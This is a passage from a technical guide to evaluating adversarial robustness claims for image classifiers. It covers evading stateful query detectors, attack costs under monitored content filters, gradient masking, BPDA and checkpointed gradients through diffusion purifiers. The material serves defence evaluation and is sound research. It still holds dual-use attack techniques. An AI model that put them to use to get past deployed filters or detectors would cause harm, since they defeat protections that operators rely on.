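A claim should include a cap of 1,000 queries only if the deployed system enforces it. The system might do this by keeping a record of past queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed searching such a record for sequences that look like an attack in progress. Query attacks usually submit many nearly identical images, so later systems such as Blacklight flag queries that closely resemble earlier ones.

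An attacker can adapt to this too. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) used the first queries to learn how the detector behaves and then chose later ones to avoid it. Success rates against recent defences rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. The label-only attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) varies its queries at random. Blacklight never detected it, but caught competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time. Both attacks used only queries, so their success counts against the defences' own claims.

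A detector can also flag queries that resemble each other less closely, but it will then reject more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives limits on this trade-off. Stills from a CCTV camera, for example, resemble one another even when nobody is attacking (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, 2026). A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate on the traffic the system will receive.

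### When computing time is a real limit

Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Ten times the steps takes about ten times as long, and an attacker working offline can usually wait.

This is true even of defences that take a lot of computation to run. Kassis and colleagues needed about 75 seconds per attack step on ImageNet, with eight purified copies on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, 100 steps take about two hours and 1,000 take about 21. Someone who wants to get a single image past the defence can wait that long, but an evaluator running 1,000 steps on each of 256 images would need about 222 days on the same processor. Evaluators therefore often have to use fewer steps than an attacker could, and their report should present this as a limit of the test, not of the attacker.

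A check that takes less computation is to double the number of steps on a few inputs and see whether more attacks succeed. Extra search often brings diminishing returns. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a wider search at each step helped only up to a point. But Carlini and colleagues cite a case that took a million steps, so the evaluator has to check each time whether the success rate has levelled off.

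Cost is a more serious barrier when every attempt passes through a system that someone else monitors. A content filter may suspend an account that uploads forbidden images, for example. Debenedetti and colleagues express the attacker's cost as

$$Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts those the filter flags, $c_0$ is the basic cost of a query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of a flagged one. Suppose a query costs a tenth of a cent and each flagged one costs a dollar for a new account. RayS, with 244 of its 328 queries flagged, would cost about $244. Another label-only attack, HopSkipJump, would cost about $1,793, with 1,789 of 3,591 flagged.

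In every attack they measured, a filter would flag at least half the queries. They then redesigned RayS to cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, but the new version needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many harmless queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the idea to any relative weighting of flagged and harmless queries. An evaluator who argues that a defence makes attacks need too many queries to be practical should report both counts and try an attack designed to keep flagged queries low.

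### How these limits compare with real attackers

Academic threat models often give the attacker too much access. Of the 271 practitioners surveyed in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, only 4.1% gave outsiders the access that a white-box attack needs, against 34.6% for a black-box attack. The number of queries allowed tended towards extremes. About 37% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100 and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that 8 of 11 published black-box attacks required. Roughly 24% allowed more than 1,000, and a defence tested only up to that number has no evidence to offer them. (Almost a fifth of participants did not answer this question.)

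Real attackers also tend to use simple tactics, according to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Attack papers, too, can assume that attackers have unrealistic capabilities. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) examines a supposedly realistic attack on a healthcare model that would have needed help from technical staff, who could have bypassed the model altogether.

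However, the usual limits on the size of the change are often too strict. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that a real attacker need not keep a change imperceptible. Altered malware, for instance, only has to keep working. A defence can therefore pass a sound test of its stated claim even though that claim assumes an unrealistic attacker.

The table sets out which tests bear on common claims, and what an evaluator may conclude from them.

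| Claim | Admissible test | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Withstands per-pixel changes up to 8/255 | Any method, if every pixel stays within 8/255 | Successes lower the robust accuracy for this claim; larger changes show only where protection may end |
| Withstands imperceptible changes | Changes within a stated perceptual limit, with evidence that people do not notice them | Successes count against the claim, even if they exceed a per-pixel limit |
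| Improves robustness in general | Several types of change that the designers did not train on, scored by the worst result | Robustness to the listed changes at the listed strengths |
| Withstands attackers who receive scores, up to 1,000 queries | Any attack that uses the outputs, including labels alone, within 1,000 queries | Resistance to the attacks tried within that budget; no conclusion about more queries or public weights |
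| Detects attacks from the query history | Attacks that vary their queries to avoid detection, plus ordinary traffic | Detection of the attacks tried, at the measured false-alarm rate |
| Makes attacks too expensive | More steps until success levels off, or total and flagged queries on a monitored system | A barrier only at the stated prices, and only for the attacks tried |

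## Telling a robust defence from a failed attack

Robust accuracy can stay high only because the attack was too weak, even if the attack respected every limit in the threat model. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding an error in it, without disproving the theorem. Likewise, a reviewer who shows that an attack was too weak can disregard the result without offering a better attack.

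### Gradient masking and its forms

Most attacks follow the gradient, so they often fail when a defence masks it, even though the adversarial examples are still there. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step that is not differentiable or because of numerical error. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the slope is zero, yet moving from 111 to 113 changes the result from 96 to 128.
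- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices. A gradient computed from one draw may point the wrong way for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, such as a defence that runs a network repeatedly on its own output. If each of 50 passes halves the gradient, less than a trillionth of it remains at the end. If each pass doubles it, it grows about a quadrillionfold.

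Seven of nine defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Some designers had masked the gradients unintentionally, and two later cases show how easily this happens.

### A front end that hides a weak classifier

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of an existing image classifier. This front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients pass through. They trained only the front end, using adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and in extremely small steps. The trained front end barely alters an image.

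The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel. Dashes mark attacks that Boytsov and colleagues did not run because PGD had already succeeded.

| Attack | Classifier alone | With front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, five restarts | 0% | 88% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | – | 75% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 1% |
| PGD with slopes estimated from outputs | 3% | 5% |
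| PGD with BPDA | – | 0% |

BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the real defence on the forward pass but uses a differentiable stand-in to compute the gradient. Here the stand-in left the image unchanged, and the attack reduced accuracy from 88% to zero.

Square Attack exposes the problem in a single model, but randomness can hide it again. Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles of three such models that use one at random for each query. When AutoAttack detects a randomised defence, it prints a warning and recommends its randomised version, but they found the warning easy to miss. The randomised version averages gradients over repeated draws, but it contains only gradient attacks, so it leaves out Square Attack.

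In one ensemble, the classifiers behind the front ends were adversarially trained with a perturbation limit of 2/255. The ensemble's accuracy was 94.4% without an attack, 92.4% after the gradient attacks, and 90.8% when Square Attack was added. Adversarial examples prepared without the front ends lowered it to 18.2%, so even the full set of AutoAttack methods tested overstated robust accuracy by more than 70 percentage points.

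AutoAttack can work against random ensembles. On three ensembles of differently built models without front ends, it reduced accuracy to 29%, 42% and 47%, slightly below the individual models' average accuracy under PGD. Its problems elsewhere came from defences that combined randomness with masked gradients.

### A ballot classifier with no defence

Masking can occur even when nobody has tried to defend the model. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. With the largest attack budget, 255/255, the attacker can set every pixel to any value and so turn a blank bubble into a filled one, which should reduce accuracy to zero. A ResNet-20, a standard image network, kept 16.6% accuracy under both PGD and a related attack that adds momentum to the search.

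| Allowed change per pixel | PGD, cross-entropy loss | AutoAttack's PGD, cross-entropy loss | AutoAttack's PGD, score-difference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 16.6% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 16.6% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% |

The cause was a rounding error. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's two scores is $\tilde y-y$, where $\tilde y$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. The scores for one filled bubble were 49.2 and −48.6, so the probability of the wrong class should have been about $3\times10^{-43}$, but the computer rounded it to zero. The prediction then equalled the label, so the gradient was exactly zero.

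For a similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the wrong class had a probability of about $10^{-16}$. PGD can still attack this image because it uses only the sign of each slope, so it takes a full step however small the slope is, unless the slope is zero.

Zero gradients seem to account for the 16.6%. Mahmood and colleagues found a zero gradient at the first step for 17.9% of 1,000 sampled bubbles. For a second ResNet-20, trained only on clear marks, all 1,000 had a zero gradient, and PGD left its accuracy at 100% for every budget.

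They repaired the attack by changing the loss to $\max_{j\ne y}z_j-z_y$, the highest score among the incorrect classes minus the score $z_y$ of the correct class. This loss avoids the rounding problem because it does not convert scores to probabilities. Under the repaired attack, the accuracy of the network in the table fell to 0% at the smallest budget. The network trained on clear marks still classified every bubble correctly at 8/255, but its accuracy fell to 50% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255. Masking is therefore evidence that the attack is faulty, and the model may still have some robustness.

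### Five warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five signs of gradient masking. Each is a result that a working attack would not produce, so an evaluator can spot a failed attack without knowing the model's true robustness.

**One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full allowed amount. PGD can correct its course along the way, so it should do at least as well when the evaluator runs both on the same images with the same limit. On the ballot network trained on clear marks, FGSM reduced accuracy to 0% at the full budget, while three iterative attacks left it at 100%. Zero gradients alone do not explain this, since FGSM relies on the same first gradient. If PGD does beat FGSM, that is only weak evidence that the attacks worked. On the network in the table, FGSM left accuracy at 48.0% at the full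 budget and PGD left it at 16.6%, when both figures should have been zero.

**Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** A white-box attacker can use everything a black-box attacker has, so the white-box attack should do at least as well. Evaluators can test for this by running Square Attack, or PGD with estimated slopes, and counting the images that only the black-box attack defeats. For comparison, Boytsov and colleagues report a normal result on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without a front end, where attacks using estimated slopes left 53% accuracy and attacks using true gradients left 42%. If the black-box attack does worse, it may itself be failing, as Square Attack did against the random ensemble.

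**Unlimited attacks do not always succeed.** This suggests a faulty attack, because an attacker with no limit on the change can replace the image with one from another class. To check, the evaluator repeats the attack with the limit set to the full pixel range and enough steps to cross it. An attack that passes can find errors when they are plentiful, but it may still miss the few that lie within a limit of 8/255.

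**Random search finds what the gradient attack missed.** For images that survived the attack, *Obfuscated Gradients* suggests trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit. A directed search should not lose to guessing. If a fraction $p$ of the allowed region causes errors, the chance that $N$ random points include at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a fraction $p$ of points are errors, the chance that 100,000 random points include at least one error is about 63% when $p$ is one in 100,000, but only 1% when $p$ is one in ten million. Finding none therefore rules out only common errors, and a single rare error is enough for an attacker.

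**A larger budget does not raise the success rate.** Every image allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. To check for this symptom, the evaluator plots accuracy against budget, from zero to the full range. The accuracy of another ballot network, a VGG-16, fell to 0% at 64/255 and then rose to 45.3% at 255/255. PGD's constant 16.6% is a milder form of the same symptom. For Boytsov and colleagues' front-end models, accuracy fell slowly and did not reach zero even at the full range. A smooth curve that reaches zero suggests that the attack works at large budgets, but it may still be weak at the budget in the claim.

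*Obfuscated Gradients* cautions that these signs may not cover every case of masking. It found no sign of masking in the adversarial training defence of Mądry and colleagues, who had run all of these tests in their own evaluation.

### Controls

An attack can be checked by repeating it with the defence removed, since the undefended model is known to be vulnerable. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier should fall to about 0% at a perturbation size of 8/255. If it does not, the attack code or its settings are probably wrong. When a defence has several parts, removing them one at a time shows which part stops the attack.

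The evaluator should also test the full defence on adversarial examples that defeat the undefended model. This exposed the ensemble with front ends. The test is much less informative if the examples fail, because a defence can disrupt examples made without it and still be easy to attack directly. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that combines JPEG compression of images with a layer that distorts the model's scores. The defended model was 74% accurate on examples made for the undefended model, but 1% accurate when the attack targeted the whole defence.

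Trying both targeted and untargeted attacks checks the choice of loss. Any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so a perfect untargeted attack would never do worse than a targeted one. Real untargeted attacks sometimes do worse because, as Tramèr and colleagues found, a targeted attack can be easier to formulate. On CIFAR-10, the evaluator can target each of the nine wrong classes in turn and count the attack as successful on an image if any attempt succeeds. If this works on many images where the untargeted attack failed, the untargeted loss needs improvement.

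Testing a model with random noise takes little compute and gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy. The evaluator adds one random change of the allowed size to each image and measures accuracy. Robust accuracy on the same images cannot be higher than this figure, because an attacker could have used the same changes. If a model scores 55% with noise and 60% under the attack, the attack has missed errors that one random change per image was enough to cause.

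Where a certified lower bound exists, the evaluator can concentrate further effort on the images that survived the attack but that the proof does not cover. An attack result below the bound would mean there is an error, such as an altered image outside the limit or a bug in the proof software. Talluri cites a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that revealed such bugs in three established neural-network verifiers.

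### Planting adversarial examples

All these checks share a difficulty: the evaluator does not know whether the defended model has adversarial examples to find. Zimmermann and colleagues get round it by building a modified model that certainly has some. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sample random points well inside the allowed region, and others exactly at its edge.
2. Run all of them through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the resulting features.
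3. Train a new last layer that labels the inner points, including the original image, as class 0 and the edge points as class 1. Skip the image if the layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, and check whether it finds a class 1 point within the limit.

Every edge point is constructed to be an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none has failed. Apart from the new layer, the network stays the same, which preserves most of whatever obstructed the attack. The new layer's weights are rescaled so that its scores stay in the original range, because very large or small scores can by themselves make an attack fail.

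The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also run a random attack with about as many guesses as the real attack has queries. If the random attack does almost as well, the test is too easy to be informative. They recommend starting with the hardest version, in which the new layer's boundary runs close to the edge points, and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If the attack doesn't reach that level on any version, it fails the test. A good attack can fail if the test is too hard, since the planted examples may be harder to find than those in the real model.

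For defences that include a detector, the planted examples have to escape detection. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass the test, because the detector may rarely react to the modified task. A second, inverted test therefore requires the attack to find examples that the detector flags, and a sound attack has to pass both tests.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. Two of those 11 defences had not been broken before:

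- The attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04. Its code let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing them and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0 and cut robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.
- The attack on a detector by Yang and colleagues scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, because it targeted only the classifier. A new attack on both parts scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

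Two of the flawed evaluations passed the planted-example test. In one, the attack worked correctly but was given the model's predicted label instead of the true one. When the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test cannot detect this error because the modified model always classifies the original image correctly. Evaluators can prevent it by counting every image the model misclassifies without an attack as a failure of the model. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

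All 13 evaluations turned out to be flawed, so the figure of 11 measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, not how often it rejects a good one. The improved attacks give some idea of how often it does that. Nine passed the test and four failed, although all 13 had greatly reduced the measured robustness. The four that failed may still have been weaker than necessary. Against one of the four defences involved, AutoAttack's PGD left 8.16% accuracy, while FAB, another of its attacks, left 0.71% and passed even the harder versions of the test.

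The standard test requires a network with a linear last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to two other designs, but they expect that adapting it to some others, such as classifiers based on generative models, will be difficult or impossible.

### Indicators of attack failure

The planted-example test shows that an attack is too weak, but not why. Pintor and colleagues look for the cause with six indicators, most of which are measured during the attack.

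| Indicator | When it fires | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero or cannot be computed | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very close to the image | Average the gradient over random draws |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless image | Keep the best image found |
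| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the stand-in model but not the real defence | Attack a closer approximation of the full defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

To measure incomplete optimisation, they track $\hat L^{(i)}$, the lowest loss reached by step $i$ (their attacks minimise the loss), and compute

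$$D=\frac{|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i\hat L^{(i)}-\min_i\hat L^{(i)}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of steps. If the lowest loss fell from 4.0 to 1.0 over the whole attack, and from 1.15 to 1.0 in the last ten steps, $D$ is 0.15/3, or 5%. The attack was still making progress when it stopped.

Silent success is purely a programming error, yet Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries.

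The order of the checks saves computation. The evaluator first looks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on about ten images, since either problem would make a full run pointless. After running the full attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and none of these problems has appeared, the evaluator runs it on a few images with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

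Pintor and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 images per model. No indicator fired for an ordinary classifier, which PGD reduced to 0% accuracy, or for an adversarially trained one, which kept 48%. At least one fired for each of seven other defences, and the repairs lowered the measured accuracy of all seven. A defence that trains several models to disagree fell from 48% to 0% when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of 10. k-Winners-Take-All fell from 67% to 9%, and its true accuracy under attack may be lower, because two indicators still fired on some images.

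Testing a defence with one loss function is not enough, because an attack can fail with one loss and succeed with another. Against defensive distillation, which produces extremely confident predictions, AutoAttack's PGD left 99% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with its alternative loss. Against a defence built from detectors, cross-entropy was the stronger choice, leaving 3% accuracy compared with 68% for the alternative. A large gap between the results for two losses is a reason to examine the weaker one before trusting either on a similar defence.

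Pintor and colleagues ran the same two attacks on six recent models with published robustness claims, and for every model the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images. They call all six evaluations unreliable. That is a fair judgement of the attacks, but only a better attack could show how far the models' robust accuracy at 8/255 is from the reported values.

### Whether an automatic test can catch every case

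No existing test tells a robust defence from a failed attack, and the researchers who propose such tests say so. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but cannot show that no bugs remain. Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation.

Readers can infer too much from published success rates. Talluri reports that an automated screen correctly identified masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. The other 8% were false alarms, but the figure does not show how many masked models the screen missed, which matters more to someone relying on a clean result.

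A given test can also miss some kinds of failure. Tramèr and colleagues describe attacks whose loss is a poor guide to success, so even maximising it perfectly may not produce an error. The indicator for incomplete optimisation would not fire, because the search has finished properly. An unlimited attack or a planted example might expose the problem, but only if the loss also misleads the search in those tests.

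Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences they broke. For each defence, they read the paper and code, looked for reasons the original attack might have failed, and built a new attack to test those reasons.

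## Obtaining a usable gradient when the defence alters it

Once a test has exposed a masked gradient, the evaluator needs a better one. Five repairs are available, and it makes sense to try them in this order:

1. Compute the exact gradient through every step of the defence, so that the attack follows the true slope of the system.
2. Rewrite the defence or the loss so that it leads to the same answers through operations with a usable slope. The score-difference loss that repaired the attack on the ballot classifiers is an example.
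3. Use BPDA, which keeps the defence's real output and approximates only the slope.
4. Change variables, so that the attack searches only among inputs that the defence should leave unchanged. It cannot find adversarial examples outside that set.
5. Search without a gradient, for instance with Square Attack. This works on any defence that returns scores, but usually takes many more queries.

An exact gradient comes first only if it is also informative, which rules it out for a defence that rounds its input.

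### Deriving BPDA

Suppose a defence $g$ processes the input $x$ and passes the result to a classifier, and let $\ell(u)$ be the classifier's loss on a processed input $u$. By the chain rule, the attacker needs

$$\nabla_x\,\ell(g(x))=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u\,\ell(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The gradient through a defence $g$ is the product of an ordinary classifier gradient and the Jacobian $J_g(x)$, which gives the slope of each output of $g$ with respect to each input. If $g$ rounds its input, the Jacobian is zero at almost every $x$, so the product is zero too.

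BPDA replaces only the Jacobian. The attacker chooses a differentiable function $s$ that behaves much like $g$, runs the real defence to obtain $u=g(x)$, and uses $J_s(x)$ in place of $J_g(x)$.

Many defences, such as denoising or compression, return an image close to the one they received. The attacker can then use $s(x)=x$, whose Jacobian is the identity matrix, and the formula shrinks to

$$\nabla_x\,\ell(g(x))\approx\nabla_u\,\ell(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

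In practice, the attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies the resulting step to the uncleaned one.

Consider a model with one input $x$ and the score $2g(x)-1.1$, where $g$ rounds to the nearest 0.1. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The input is 0.62, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.08. Since $g(0.62)=0.6$, the score is 0.1. The true slope is zero, so PGD does not change the input. BPDA replaces $g$ with the identity when computing the gradient, which gives a slope of 2, so the attacker lowers $x$. With steps of 0.02, the input goes to 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56, and the score does not change. The fourth step reaches 0.54, where $g$ falls to 0.5, the score becomes −0.1 and the label flips.

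A gradient-free search would also succeed here. The score is −0.1 at 0.54 and 0.3 at 0.70, the two ends of the allowed range, so comparing the scores gives the right direction. With thousands of pixels, the same approach needs far more queries.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which introduced BPDA, reports that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack using exact gradients because each step is slightly wrong. The stand-in should be used only in the backward pass. Using it in the forward pass as well made the attack completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times weaker against another defence, thermometer encoding.

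### The ICLR 2018 defences

Of the seven ICLR 2018 defences with masked gradients, the same paper's attacks broke six completely and one partly. The attacks kept to the threat models the designers had chosen, so the results count directly against the original claims. The last two rows of the table are the defences without masked gradients.

| Defence | Dataset and limit | Attack | Accuracy left |
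|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | BPDA | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | High-confidence examples made without the detector | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, $\ell_2$ 0.005 | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | EOT | 0% |
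| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, $\ell_2$ 0.005 | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | Ordinary gradient attack | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.015 | Ordinary gradient attack | 15% |

(The $\ell_2$ limits are normalised by the number of pixels. EOT averages gradients over a defence's random draws. Where designers combined a masking defence with adversarial training, the figure is for the defence alone.)

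Thermometer encoding shows that a masked gradient can spoil training as well as testing. It turns each pixel value into a row of binary digits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged. The designers' special attack for such inputs reduced accuracy to 50%. BPDA, using a smooth ramp in place of each digit's jump, reduced accuracy to 1% at half the allowed change and 0% at the full amount.

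The designers had also trained a model on adversarial examples from their own attack and reported 80% robust accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Their attack had been too weak to produce good training examples.

Attacking the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which its designers had not intended as a defence, required none of the five repairs. The detector measures how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours inside the network. An attacker can differentiate that measure, but the gradient is calculated for the current neighbours, which change as the image moves. The attack worked once the researchers left the detector out of the loss and aimed for confident misclassifications.

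### Changing variables

Defense-GAN was the one defence that attacks broke only partly. It has a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image of a digit. To classify an input, the defence searches for the $z$ whose image is closest to the input, then classifies that image instead. The search runs many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points. When the designers differentiated through the whole search, their attack fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on how much the input could change.

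A change of variables removes the search from the calculation. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ with

$$g(h(z))=h(z)\quad\text{for all }z$$

and writes the input as $x=h(z)$. The defence should leave such an input alone, so the attacker can optimise $z$ through $h$ and the classifier without differentiating $g$. For Defense-GAN the natural choice is $h=G$, and the attack minimises

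$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell_{\text{adv}}(G(z))$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attack succeeded on every image, and the changes were on average 1.46 times as large as those needed without the defence. Each image took 50,000 steps, but these ran in under a minute because each step passes through the generator only once.

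However, this success was against an idealised Defense-GAN that always finds the closest image. The real search is imperfect, so it replaced the adversarial images with slightly different ones that the classifier got right. The researchers then used BPDA instead, which left the 55% in the table. An evaluator who changes variables should therefore run every result through the real defence before counting it. The 55% also depends on the flaws of one search procedure, so it is weak evidence of how a more accurate version would do.

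### Long purification chains

Some purification defences have an exact gradient, but ordinary software needs too much memory to compute it. DiffPure, for example, removes its added noise on CIFAR-10 in about 100 differentiable steps, each of which runs a large network. To apply the chain rule backwards, the software stores the intermediate values inside every network call, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured this on another purifier, which uses 1,500 steps. A graphics processor with 16 GB of memory could not go beyond 150 steps for a single small image.

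The DiffPure paper uses the adjoint method to avoid the problem. The method treats purification as a continuous process described by a differential equation. Starting from the purified image and the gradient there, it solves a second equation backwards in time, which carries the gradient back to the input and reconstructs the intermediate images. This needs little memory, but the computer solves both equations in finite steps, so the reconstructed images can differ from the ones the defence produced, making the gradient only approximate.

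Checkpointing recovers the exact gradient by doing part of the work twice:

1. Run the purification forwards, and save only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the final image.
3. Load the image saved before the last step, repeat that one step with the same noise, and carry the gradient back through it.
4. Discard the step's intermediate values, and repeat for the step before, until the gradient reaches the input.

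If $x_t$ is the image with $t$ steps still to run, $z_t$ the noise and $D$ one purification step, each pass through the third stage computes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial D(x_t,z_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

For example, suppose two steps each square their input, starting from 3. The forward run saves the inputs 3 and 9 and ends at 81. The backward run uses these saved inputs to compute the slope of the last step, $2\times9=18$, and then the first, $2\times3=6$. Their product is 108, which matches the derivative of $x^4$ at 3.

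The saved images accumulate, but 1,500 small colour images take only about 18 MB at four bytes per value. The main drawback is time, which Du and colleagues found roughly doubled.

With checkpointed gradients, they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from the reported 70.64% to 42.75%, averaging the model's scores over 50 purifications of each image. With a single purification, which is closer to how the designers scored their defence, robust accuracy was 45.69%. These attacks used AutoAttack's version of PGD, and ordinary PGD gave similar results. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) had already independently reached almost the same number in *ADBM*.

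| Gradient through DiffPure | Li and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint, as DiffPure's designers reported | 71.29% | 70.64% |
| Surrogate | 51.13% | 50.39% |
| Exact, by checkpointing | 45.83% | 43.53% |

(The exact and surrogate rows are for PGD, and Du and colleagues' figures in those rows are for a single purification.)

Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim's surrogate method computes the gradient through a version of the purification with fewer, longer steps, then tests the finished image against the full defence. In Du and colleagues' tests, it took about 4 minutes per image, compared with 18 for checkpointing. However, in both studies it left the measured accuracy 5 to 7 percentage points too high. The adjoint method lacks the surrogate's speed advantage, since it took 23 minutes.

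Exact gradients alone were not enough. An earlier checkpointed attack on DiffPure had left its accuracy at 53.52%, which Li and colleagues attributed to too few attack steps or too few random samples. They used 200 steps with 20 samples per step. Doubling either number changed the result by less than half a percentage point, within the variation between their three runs, so the attack had probably converged.

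That test runs the diffusion network 400,000 times for each image, and recent papers disagree about whether it justifies that much computation. *NADD* (2026) still relies on the surrogate method and BPDA because full gradients need so much computation, while *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients with 200 steps and 20 samples. A surrogate result is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, though a looser one. An evaluator without enough compute to use exact gradients on every image could use them on a subset and report the gap between the exact and surrogate results.

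Shortening the defence itself may also save computation. Li and colleagues replaced DiffPure's sampler with one that adds no fresh noise while denoising. Using 100 steps instead of five increased the computation needed to attack the defence without making it more robust. Robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 steps and 42.16% with five, and cutting the steps lowered accuracy without an attack only from 93.50% to 92.38%.

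### Faults in checkpointed gradients

Checkpointing gives an exact gradient only if the second run of each step reproduces the first. Kassis and colleagues inspected earlier attack code and found several errors that either made the second run differ from the first or made the gradient wrong for other reasons. They measured most of the effects on a single CIFAR-10 image.

- Too few samples. Attackers average the gradient over several random purifications, and earlier work typically used 10 to 20. The variation between repeated estimates kept falling until about 64.
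- Mismatched time steps. A widely used library for solving such equations stores time in one numerical format, while the checkpointing code used another. Tiny rounding differences built up until, at DiffPure's usual setting, the error was as large as the correct gradient.
- Unreproduced noise. In plain DiffPure this matters little, because noise that is simply added does not affect the slope. In a defence whose later calculations depend on the noise, repeating a step with fresh noise gives the slope of a different computation. Even without fresh noise, the graphics software could choose a different routine on the second run, which caused a relative error of about 0.007%.
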